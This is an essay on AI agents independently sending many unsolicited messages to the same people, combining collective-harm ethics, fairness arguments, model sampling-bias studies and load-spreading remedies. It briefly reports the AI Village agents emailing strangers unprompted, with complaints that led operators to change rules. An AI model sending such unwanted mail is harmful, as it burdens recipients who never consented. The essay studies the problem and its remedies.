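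Consent matters even without duplication or overload. Rob Pike was furious about an unsolicited thank-you email, and lack of time to read it can't explain his anger. A project that publishes an address for security reports has invited those reports, but not compliments or requests for money. *Mental Integrity in the Attention Economy* (2022) argues that people have a right to attention, which underlies some of our complaints about distraction. Such a right can't plausibly forbid every unsolicited letter, because strangers could then never offer each other help. But it helps explain why a sender's good intentions aren't enough to justify a message.

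### Fame has always brought mail

Well-known people have long received letters from strangers, and many have secretaries, standard replies or a habit of not answering. A full inbox is therefore not necessarily a new problem, which is why excess concentration matters more than the total number of contacts.

But the number of messages people received in the past depended partly on the effort of writing them. *Attention Scarcity*, a set of slides on marketing, gives an economic argument that marketers use too much of other people's attention because they usually lose nothing by using it. A person who writes a thoughtful letter gives up an hour, which discourages them from writing a hundred, but an agent's operator may pay only a few cents. Agents may also choose people who are unknown to the public and have had no reason to hire a secretary, such as the maker of a well-documented tool.

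No published case shows agents overwhelming a famous individual. Premise 5 is therefore well supported for some software projects, where maintainers have described the extra work, but it is still a forecast for experts and charities.

### The harmless torturers

Even if the letters become a burden, each sender could say that one polite letter does no harm. Parfit tested this defence with a story about a thousand torturers. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a separate victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

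Parfit thinks each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and he offers two explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer causes a thousand tiny harms that add up to a large one. The second is that the torturers together inflict great suffering, which can make each one's act wrong even if no single act harms anyone. He prefers to rely on the second because fewer people dispute it.

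Letters are an easier case than switches in one way, because the recipient can notice the two minutes it takes to read one. Sixty letters take two hours, and we can count that as a burden without believing in imperceptible harm. It is harder to say whether each sender is to blame for a total that none of them could see.

Parfit's principle has a condition about knowledge. It condemns a member of the group only if that member knows how the acts combine and believes that enough others will act. An agent that sends a private email usually has no such information, and neither does its operator, so the principle doesn't condemn them. A company that runs a model for thousands of customers is better placed to notice that many agents are writing to one person, though it would have to look for the pattern. (Nobody has this overview of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.)

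French harassment law has a similar condition. According to a court guide on justice.fr (2025), since 2018 a person who acted only once can be guilty if several people target the same victim one after another. They need not have coordinated, but they must know that their acts amount to repetition. The text of the offence, reproduced by the Council of Europe, also requires that the acts have the purpose or effect of worsening the victim's living conditions so much that their physical or mental health suffers. Sixty polite letters would almost never meet that test, but the law shows that a legal system can hold individuals responsible for uncoordinated acts that together cause harm.

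Ignorance stops being an excuse once someone explains the problem. Sanchez gives the analogy of a foreign visitor who uses an offensive word without knowing what it means, and becomes blameworthy if they keep using it after being told. The operators of the AI Village were in much the same position once people had complained about the Christmas emails, and they changed the rules the next day.

People gang up on targets without any help from AI. *Are We All 'Harmless Torturers' Now?* (Bloom and Jordan, 2018) applies Parfit's story to social media, where one ugly comment may hardly matter but a thousand likes and several hundred mocking replies can crush somebody. This is a fair reason not to treat agents as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't excuse the harm they do, since few people think online mobs are harmless. If anything, the people in a mob are more to blame than an agent's operator,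 because they can usually see how many others have already joined in.

### Whether one letter must make a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that we can condemn such acts without appealing to groups at all. One of his examples is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken. (Strictly, a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total turns out to be a multiple of 25, and then every customer could have prevented the last order.)

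The same reasoning applies to a maintainer who gives up an evening for every 25 reports. A single report probably won't make the maintainer lose an evening, but the expected loss is 1/25 of an evening. A sender who wants to do more good than harm should weigh that loss against the report's expected value, which may be high for a new bug and is close to zero for a known duplicate.

The torture machine is harder for Kagan because it seems to have no threshold, but he argues that it must have one. He imagines asking the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000. The answer at 0 is "no". If no setting felt different from the one before, the answer would also be "no" at every later setting, including 1,000, where the victim is in agony. That is absurd, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference, and each torturer risks being the one who causes it.

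The philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that a victim's answer could change at some point without the latest step being the reason. In a passage that *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes, she compares this to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts while somebody raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. When the voltage is close enough to one kilovolt, a small disturbance in the machine or the room could make the display change, and crediting the last billionth of a volt would then be a mistake. She also argues that there may be no exact point at which a harm begins, such as a particular fish whose removal ruins a fishery.

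*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* defends Kagan on both points. Even if a disturbance sets off the change, there must be a minimum voltage at which that disturbance would have been enough, so one of the increases, perhaps an earlier one, made the difference. And a fishery without an exact breaking point may get slightly worse with each fish caught, in which case every fish matters a little.

This doesn't fully rescue the argument about pain. Spiekermann (2014) suggests in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that neighbouring steps in a series may feel the same even though the first and last feel different, just as people may be unable to tell neighbouring colour samples apart but can distinguish the first from the last. Gunnemyr adds that the thresholds in Kagan's argument needn't be noticeable. If only noticeable differences matter morally, crossing an unnoticeable threshold might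 do no harm that counts.

The dispute between Kagan and Nefsky matters less for the time that letters take than for the stress they cause. Reading each letter takes measurable time, so Kagan's conclusion holds for time even if his argument about pain fails. But there may be no single letter that makes a pleasant inbox oppressive, and Nefsky's objection is stronger against anyone who claims that there must be one.

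A more practical objection is that the average effect can be misleading. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues against the kind of reply Kagan gives. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes the argument, knowing about buffers in a supply chain can make us confident that we are far from the point where one purchase matters. A celebrity's staff are such a buffer, because one more letter will almost never take any of the celebrity's own time. Kagan's calculation fits a volunteer who reads everything much better, because the volunteer has no buffer.

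A sender also isn't at fault merely because many others could have contacted the same person. Nefsky (2023) points out in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that walking down a quiet street isn't wrong just because a stampede would follow if the whole city did the same. There has to be a real prospect that others will act the same way. For agents, that prospect depends on the overlap rate and the number of agents at work. An operator who knows that 200 agents have the same task, and that three in ten will choose the same expert, should expect about 60 of them to contact that expert.

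Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses another approach, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. He holds people accountable for the results of a joint project if they meant to contribute to it, even when their own part made no difference. This might cover people who jointly run an email campaign, but it fits correlated targeting badly because operators who have never heard of each other have no joint project.

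### From repeated rejection to repeated attention

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) ask when it is unfair for many decision-makers to treat the same person alike. They begin with a single employer who makes an arbitrary choice, such as interviewing only people who wear purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but they argue that it doesn't in itself wrong the applicants, because employers have no general duty to them to pursue their own goals efficiently. (Racial discrimination does wrong applicants, but not because it is arbitrary, and so does breaking a promise about how the employer will choose.)

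But if nearly every employer uses the same rule, someone with the wrong shoelaces can hardly find work anywhere. Excluding a person from such an important part of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman therefore object to the repetition rather than the arbitrariness. Even a rule that serves each employer well may not justify the total exclusion it causes. How serious the exclusion is depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how much they matter.

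The first half of the argument applies easily to agents. An agent that picks one cryptographer out of a hundred because of a quirk in its training wrongs neither her nor the other 99. The second half is harder to apply, because she can ignore a letter, whereas a rejected applicant can't ignore a rejection and start work. Unwanted attention becomes comparable to rejection only when it takes away something important. For instance, if she has to close her public address, she may lose contact with students and colleagues. Even if each sender had a good reason to write, none of those reasons will justify that loss.

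The argument applies better to the experts who receive fewer requests, provided the requests are worth having. In the earlier example, each of the 99 others could expect about 1.4 letters instead of the 2 that an even spread would give. If the letters offer paid work, the others have lost about 30% of their offers because of a quirk they can't discover or correct. This is a real disadvantage, but they are far from excluded. If the letters ask for free help, these experts are lucky to receive fewer. Creel and Hellman didn't need to consider this possibility, because applicants want jobs and loans.

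### Filters and what they miss

The strongest practical objection is that recipients can filter their mail, perhaps with agents of their own. Suppose that 5 of the 9.5 daily messages in the queue come from agents and 4.5 from people, and that a filter stops 90% of the agents' messages and 5% of the people's. That leaves about 4.8 messages a day, and the average delay falls from two days to about a fifth of a day. A model could also group fifty reports of the same bug, or summarise a thousand kind letters for someone who wants to know about them without reading them all.

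The filter in this example also throws away about three letters from people every two weeks. A celebrity may not mind, but a security team that loses a true report could leave its users exposed. Sorting duplicates carries the same risk, because two reports that look alike may describe different bugs. Recipients who never asked for the mail still bear part of the burden, because they have to pay for the filter, set it up and check its mistakes. And one expert's filter doesn't send the requests on to other suitable experts.

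Filters could also recreate the problem that Creel and Hellman describe. Suppose a student sends the same letter to 20 experts, each with a filter that wrongly rejects 5% of letters from people. If the filters make their mistakes independently, there is practically no chance that all 20 will reject the letter. If all the experts use the same filter and it always treats the same letter the same way, the chance is 5%, and a student whose writing resembles an agent's will reach none of the experts.

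## Ways to spread contacts out or limit them

Filters deal with messages that agents have already sent. The agents, their operators, the services they share and the companies that make their models could all act before that point. The right remedy depends on why the agents chose the same target. For example, stopping agents from copying each other does not help if each one chose the target because it is famous.

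### Drawing a name by lot

An agent can list suitable recipients and pick one at random. The final choice no longer depends on fame or the model's quirks, although both still affect who gets onto the list.

In the earlier example, 200 agents choose among 100 suitable experts, and 60 of them write to the same one. If every agent instead listed the same 20 experts and picked one at random, each of the 20 would get 10 letters on average. By chance, the busiest would typically get about 16, and the other 80 experts would get none.

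If agents choose whom to contact by lottery, the random number has to come from outside the model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. If 200 agents numbered the same 100 experts in the same order and chose this way, expert 42 would get about 156 letters, far worse than having no lottery. When the researchers told the model not to pick 42, 52% of the answers were 37. Models from five other families also favoured particular numbers.

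GPT-4o is old, but uneven choices of numbers are widespread among models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that a model would give each number, rather than asking the same question many times. The study covered 18 groups of models, all small enough to run on a desktop computer. In 15 groups, Ansari could compare models from before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and the tuned model's choices were less even in all 15. When one tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 had to choose from 1 to 30, with its reply already started as "Answer:", it gave 17 essentially every time. Tuned models almost never chose the first or last number, so if one were picking people from a numbered list, those at the two ends would hardly ever get a letter.

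Preference training made copies of a model more alike in the tests by Begin and colleagues, but it can't be the only cause of uneven choices. Jang and colleagues also found them in a Mistral model whose developer describes fine-tuning on examples but no preference training.

The models are better at stating probabilities than at making choices that follow them. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down a set of probabilities instead of making one choice at a time, it was nearly always accurate. It therefore makes sense for the model to write the list of people, with weights if some are more suitable, and for an ordinary program to pick from the list at random.

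Agents that use a tool to pick names at random can still all pick the same one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers with tools, but warns about the *seed*, the starting value from which a program calculates them. Programmers often fix the seed so that they can repeat a result. If 200 agents ran the same code with the same seed on the same list, they would all draw the same name, and that person would get 200 letters. It is safer for the operator's software to give each agent its own number. Agents made little use of such numbers in the Minority Game, but newer models have followed them reliably.

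### When a lottery is fair

One way to choose an expert is by lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that a lottery is often the fair way to allocate jobs, medicines and other goods when there aren't enough for everyone who deserves them. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea that someone has a *claim* to a good when fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a draw overrides the other's claim. A draw at least gives both a chance. Broome thinks it would be strange if a patient with a slightly weaker claim deserved no chance, so he proposes a weighted lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

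Jain and colleagues add that rankings usually make decision-makers look more certain about people's claims than they really are. Using Swiss data on unemployed people, they simulated giving help to the quarter whom a model rated most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Only about 63% of them did. Allocating half the places by lottery among people close to the cut-off reduced the model's success by only 0.8%. Lotteries also help when many decision-makers use similar rankings, because they keep the same people from losing every time. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of the expected benefit reduced by over 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

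Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger, while someone else died without it. Jain and colleagues accept the point and recommend a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among close cases.

A weighted lottery is easy to apply to letters. If one expert is clearly the best and gets three times the weight of each of the other 99, she can expect about six of the 200 letters (200 × 3/102) instead of 60. The senders may lose little, since an expert who receives 60 letters might not answer most of them.

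But the argument for a lottery is about things that people want. It works well for letters offering paid work, because the other 99 experts plausibly have claims to some of it. Nobody has a claim to receive requests for free help, and weighting the lottery by merit would give the best expert the most unpaid work. Weighting it by spare time would be fairer. A lottery is also useless when there is only one suitable recipient, as with a report of a bug in curl.

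### Changing the instructions or the search

Operators can change an agent's settings, its instructions or its access to the web. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested all three changes on models that recommended physicists. They audited 22 models for 31 days, repeating each request twice a day. They checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records, so a real physicist who had never published in the society's journals counted as a mistake.

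| Change | Who the models named | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Different names from run to run, but the same kinds of physicist | Fewer usable lists and more unmatched names, mainly from open-weight models |
| Asking for a balance of genders or ethnicities | More diversity in the quality requested, with little effect on others | More unmatched names |
| Asking for a "diverse" list in general | More gender diversity, but no reliable change in ethnicity or prominence | More unmatched names |
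| Asking only for women, only for Black physicists or only for people with few citations | A different group, as requested | The most unmatched names of all |
| Web search (two Gemini models) | Slightly more similar careers, and less gender and ethnic diversity | Fewer usable lists on most tasks |

Espín-Noboa and Méndez regard a higher temperature as a poor way to increase diversity, because it produces different names without reaching a broader range of people. But different names are still useful for correlated targeting, because two agents that write to different eminent physicists don't overload either one. Some of the extra names may be invented, though, and these don't take any load off real people.

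Asking models for less famous people is the most direct way to keep agents from choosing the same famous ones. The audit shows that this is risky, because models have less information about less famous people and make more mistakes about them. If an agent invents an expert, it may waste effort looking for an address or write to a real person with a similar name.

Web search, by contrast, left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. It also usually made lists vary more over time, although the people on them became more alike in background. Search can therefore make an agent rely less on its model's favourites, but it also makes the agent depend on whatever the search engine ranks highly.

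The third audit in the series tested whether it matters who seems to be asking. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 requests to 43 models. The requests were in three languages and came from two roles, a student looking for an adviser and a director looking for staff. They also varied in the asker's location (Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa), the field, the scholars' seniority and the number of scholars requested (one, five or ten).

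Location accounted for 31% of the variation in how geographically diverse the scholars were and 24% of the variation in their ethnic diversity, while role and language made almost no difference. Giving 200 agents different job titles may therefore achieve little, but telling each agent where its operator lives could spread the letters across countries. For many tasks, it also makes sense to prefer somebody local.

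The benefit would vary by country. Requests from Ecuador were about 30 percentage points less likely than those from Germany to produce scholars who worked in the asker's country. Requests from South Africa produced less accurate lists. Requests from Japan produced accurate lists, but the scholars on them were the least varied and the most prominent, so Japanese operators' agents might still contact the same people.

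Asking for junior professors often failed to produce them, while asking for senior ones worked much better. An operator who tells an agent to look for someone early in their career therefore can't assume that it has done so.

Asking for ten names instead of one reduced the share of real scholars who worked mainly in the right field by about 42 percentage points. An agent that runs a lottery by listing 20 experts and drawing one may therefore list many unsuitable people. It should either check every name before the draw, which takes time and money, or check only the person drawn and draw again if that person is unsuitable.

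### Mixing models

An operator with many agents can divide them among several models. This reduces concentration caused by one model's quirks, but not concentration on somebody whom every model tends to choose. In the earlier example, splitting the agents evenly between two models that tend to choose different people lowered the highest number of letters anyone could expect from 60 to about 31.

The split between models also has to be fairly even. If 160 agents use one model and 40 use the other, the recipient chosen most often by the main model can still expect about 48 letters. With three equally used models, each most often choosing a different recipient, that figure would fall to about 21.

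In the audit of 43 models, the choice of model accounted for only 2–7% of the explained variation in four measures of what kinds of scholars the models named. This suggests that mixing models will mostly redistribute letters among the same kinds of people. It doesn't show that different models named the same individuals, since two models can both prefer senior, highly cited physicists and still name different ones. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even across companies, which suggests that mixing the best models will help less than mixing good and bad ones. But operators are unlikely to want worse models just to reduce the number of messages strangers receive.

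### Registers, limits and the power of two choices

So far, no agent has known how many messages others have sent. A shared *contact register* could record each message, so that later agents could avoid people who have already received many. This would help reduce concentration whatever its cause, including when two operators independently tell their agents to write to the same person.

Each agent can draw two candidates at random, compare how many letters they have received and write to the one with fewer. This is simpler than having the register send every agent to the person with the fewest letters. *Generalized Balls into Bins* (2026) describes the method, which Azar, Broder, Karlin and Upfal analysed about thirty years ago. Computer scientists call the result "the power of two choices" because looking at one extra candidate makes a large difference.

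Suppose 10% of experts already have at least four letters. An agent that picks one expert at random will write to someone in this group 10% of the time. An agent that picks two at random and writes to the one with fewer letters will do so only if both have at least four, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Few experts therefore reach five letters. If 1% of them do, the next agent will write to someone with five or more only 0.01% of the time, so each higher count is much rarer than the one before.

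If *n* agents each send a letter to one of *n* recipients chosen at random, the busiest person gets about log *n* / log log *n* letters. If each agent instead picks two candidates at random and writes to the one with fewer letters, the busiest person gets about log log *n*, which grows far more slowly. The difference is greater when there are many more letters than recipients. Los and Sauerwald (2022) explain in *Balanced Allocations with the Choice of Noise* that with single random choices, the busiest person's excess over the average keeps growing as letters arrive, but when agents compare two candidates, it stays at about log₂ log *n* plus a constant, however many letters there are.

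The table applies these methods to the 200 letters.

| Method | Most letters that anyone expects | What the busiest person typically gets |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a favourite | 60 | About 60 |
| Two equally used models with different favourites | 31 | About 33 |
| Blind lottery among the same 20 experts | 10 | About 16 |
| Blind lottery among all 100 | 2 | 6 or 7 |
| Comparing two of the 100 | 2 | About 4 |

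Comparing two candidates also limits the damage when the agents don't draw evenly. Suppose each agent draws both candidates according to the model's skewed preferences, with a 30% chance of drawing the favourite each time. Once the favourite has more letters than anyone else, she gets another only when an agent draws her twice, which happens 9% of the time. Her total falls from 60 letters to roughly 19. If the two candidates must be different, it falls to a handful.

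All this assumes that the counts are up to date. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher simulated computer tasks that chose among 100 servers using a notice board that updated only occasionally. When every task went to the server with the shortest queue on the board, tasks overloaded the same few servers. Mitzenmacher calls this "herd behavior" and compares it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened checkout. Choosing the shorter of two random queues worked better over a wide range of delays, and often beat choosing the shortest of three. Ignoring the board and choosing at random was better only when the information was very old.

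Agents should log their own messages as they send them, because waiting for recipients to report how busy they are would be slow. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, a board that immediately recorded each new task's choice could do even better than comparing two queues. Agents that choose at the same moment need an additional method, and *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes one. Each agent broadcasts a random string, and the agents use the alphabetical order of the strings to divide up the work. With 200 agents and an agreed list of 100 experts, each expert would get exactly two letters. This wouldn't work for agents whose operators have never heard of each other, because they have no agreed list or common channel.

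A register raises privacy problems because it reveals how much mail people get and perhaps from whom. Attackers could infer from a sudden rise in reports to a security team that somebody has found a serious bug. Rounding the counts would help, and Los and Sauerwald's results suggest that small errors do little damage. When comparisons can be wrong by up to *g* letters, the busiest person's excess grows roughly in line with *g*. Counts also ignore capacity, though a charity with ten staff should appear less busy than a volunteer with the same number of letters.

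Showing models the counts could also start a cascade. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, most models treated other agents' recommendations as a reason to choose the same song, which is the wrong response here. A program should therefore compare the counts and give the model only the chosen name.

Public trackers let a second agent find out that its message is unnecessary, rather than directing the agent to somebody else. The Linux kernel's rule on AI-found bugs does this by making fixes visible. An expert could similarly publish answers to common questions. This approach works only when different agents would send the same message.

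An email service or model company could also limit how many agent messages each person receives. A limit of five a day protects the recipient whatever caused the crowding, but it lets through the earliest messages rather than the most useful ones, and one busy agent could use up the whole allowance. Ten services with this limit could still deliver 50 messages a day to the same person. Agents blocked by the limit might also all turn to the same second choice.

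### What developers could teach models

Model developers can influence far more choices than any single operator. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. An agent that has to consult "an expert" could ask its user which one. This replaces the model's preferences with users' preferences, which vary more, although many users will name famous people or tell the agent to decide.

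Asking the user before every contact would defeat much of the purpose of an agent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents often have to fill in missing details while keeping their real-world effects under control. That is good advice for an agent about to delete files, but it is harder to apply to a polite letter, which has hardly any effect until many other agents send one too.

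Developers could train models to treat each choice as a policy that every copy with a similar request would follow. Writing to the best-known cryptographer may be sensible for one agent but is a bad policy for 200. Drawing a name from a list would be better for the experts and probably for most users.

Awareness isn't enough by itself, though. Sinishaw and colleagues point out that when players need to choose differently, knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't tell them how, and may lead both to the same idea. If every copy realises that the most famous cryptographer will be busy and picks the second most famous, that person gets all the requests instead. Developers would need to combine the principle with a reliable source of random numbers, or with real differences between the agents' situations. Yuan and colleagues had more success with copies that divided the work according to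 what was on the table in front of them than with copies that tried to predict each other. An agent choosing an expert could likewise start with its operator's city or the details of the problem.

Developers could also try to undo the narrowing of a model's choices that training causes. When Jang and colleagues removed the changes that instruction tuning had made to a model's weights, its choices became more even again, but a model without those changes is worse at following instructions. Nobody has yet shown that training can spread out a model's choice of people without making its recommendations worse.

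### What recipients can do

Recipients can publish rules for agents, such as which subjects they welcome, how often an agent may write and what it should check first. Rules take little effort to write and may stop well-designed agents from sending duplicates. But they work only if agents read them, and the kernel's maintainers found that many reporters apparently hadn't seen their rules.

An opt-in channel is stronger because agents write only to people who have asked for such messages. This addresses the objection about consent, and recipients can leave if they get too many messages, but it may concentrate the mail. If 10 of the 100 experts sign up and the agents still send 200 letters, each will get 20 on average. The people who sign up may be those with something to sell rather than those best able to help. The AI Village's ban on emailing anyone who hasn't written first is stricter still,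 but operators have to choose to adopt such a rule.

None of these measures changes which names agents come up with first, so if an expert closes her inbox, the agents may just contact the next most famous expert instead.

### Spreading letters or sending fewer

Spreading letters more evenly doesn't reduce the total work, and it disturbs more people. At two minutes each, 200 letters take 6 hours and 40 minutes to read, whoever reads them. When the agents have a favourite, about 76 of the 100 experts get at least one letter, compared with about 87 when every expert is equally likely to be chosen. If the letters are unwanted thank-you notes, about 11 more people have to deal with one so that the favourite gets fewer.

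Spreading contacts evenly can also be much worse than sending them all to the most famous person, because the additional recipients may be less able to cope. Suppose that agents send 40 letters a day to a celebrity who already gets 9.5 messages a day and whose staff can handle 100. In the simple queue model, the average time to clear a message rises from about 5 minutes to 10. Suppose instead that the agents spread the 40 letters evenly over 100 volunteers, who each already get 9.5 messages a day and can handle 10. Each volunteer gets only one more letter every two or three days, but the average time to clear a message rises from 2 days to 10.

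Agents could send fewer letters by deciding at random whether to write. For the bar problem, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* gives the rule that each agent should go with a probability equal to the bar's capacity divided by the number of agents. If an expert has time for five letters and 200 agents want to write, each should write with probability 5/200, or 2.5%. But agents seldom know how many others there are, and with 2,000 agents the same 2.5% would produce 50 letters. The rule would also drop urgent letters as often as trivial ones.

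Whether to spread contacts out or limit them depends on what agents are sending. Donations and offers of paid work are worth spreading among more recipients, because sending fewer would help nobody. Duplicate bug reports are worth merging. Unsolicited compliments and sales pitches are usually better not sent, because choosing recipients by a fair lottery would still bother somebody.
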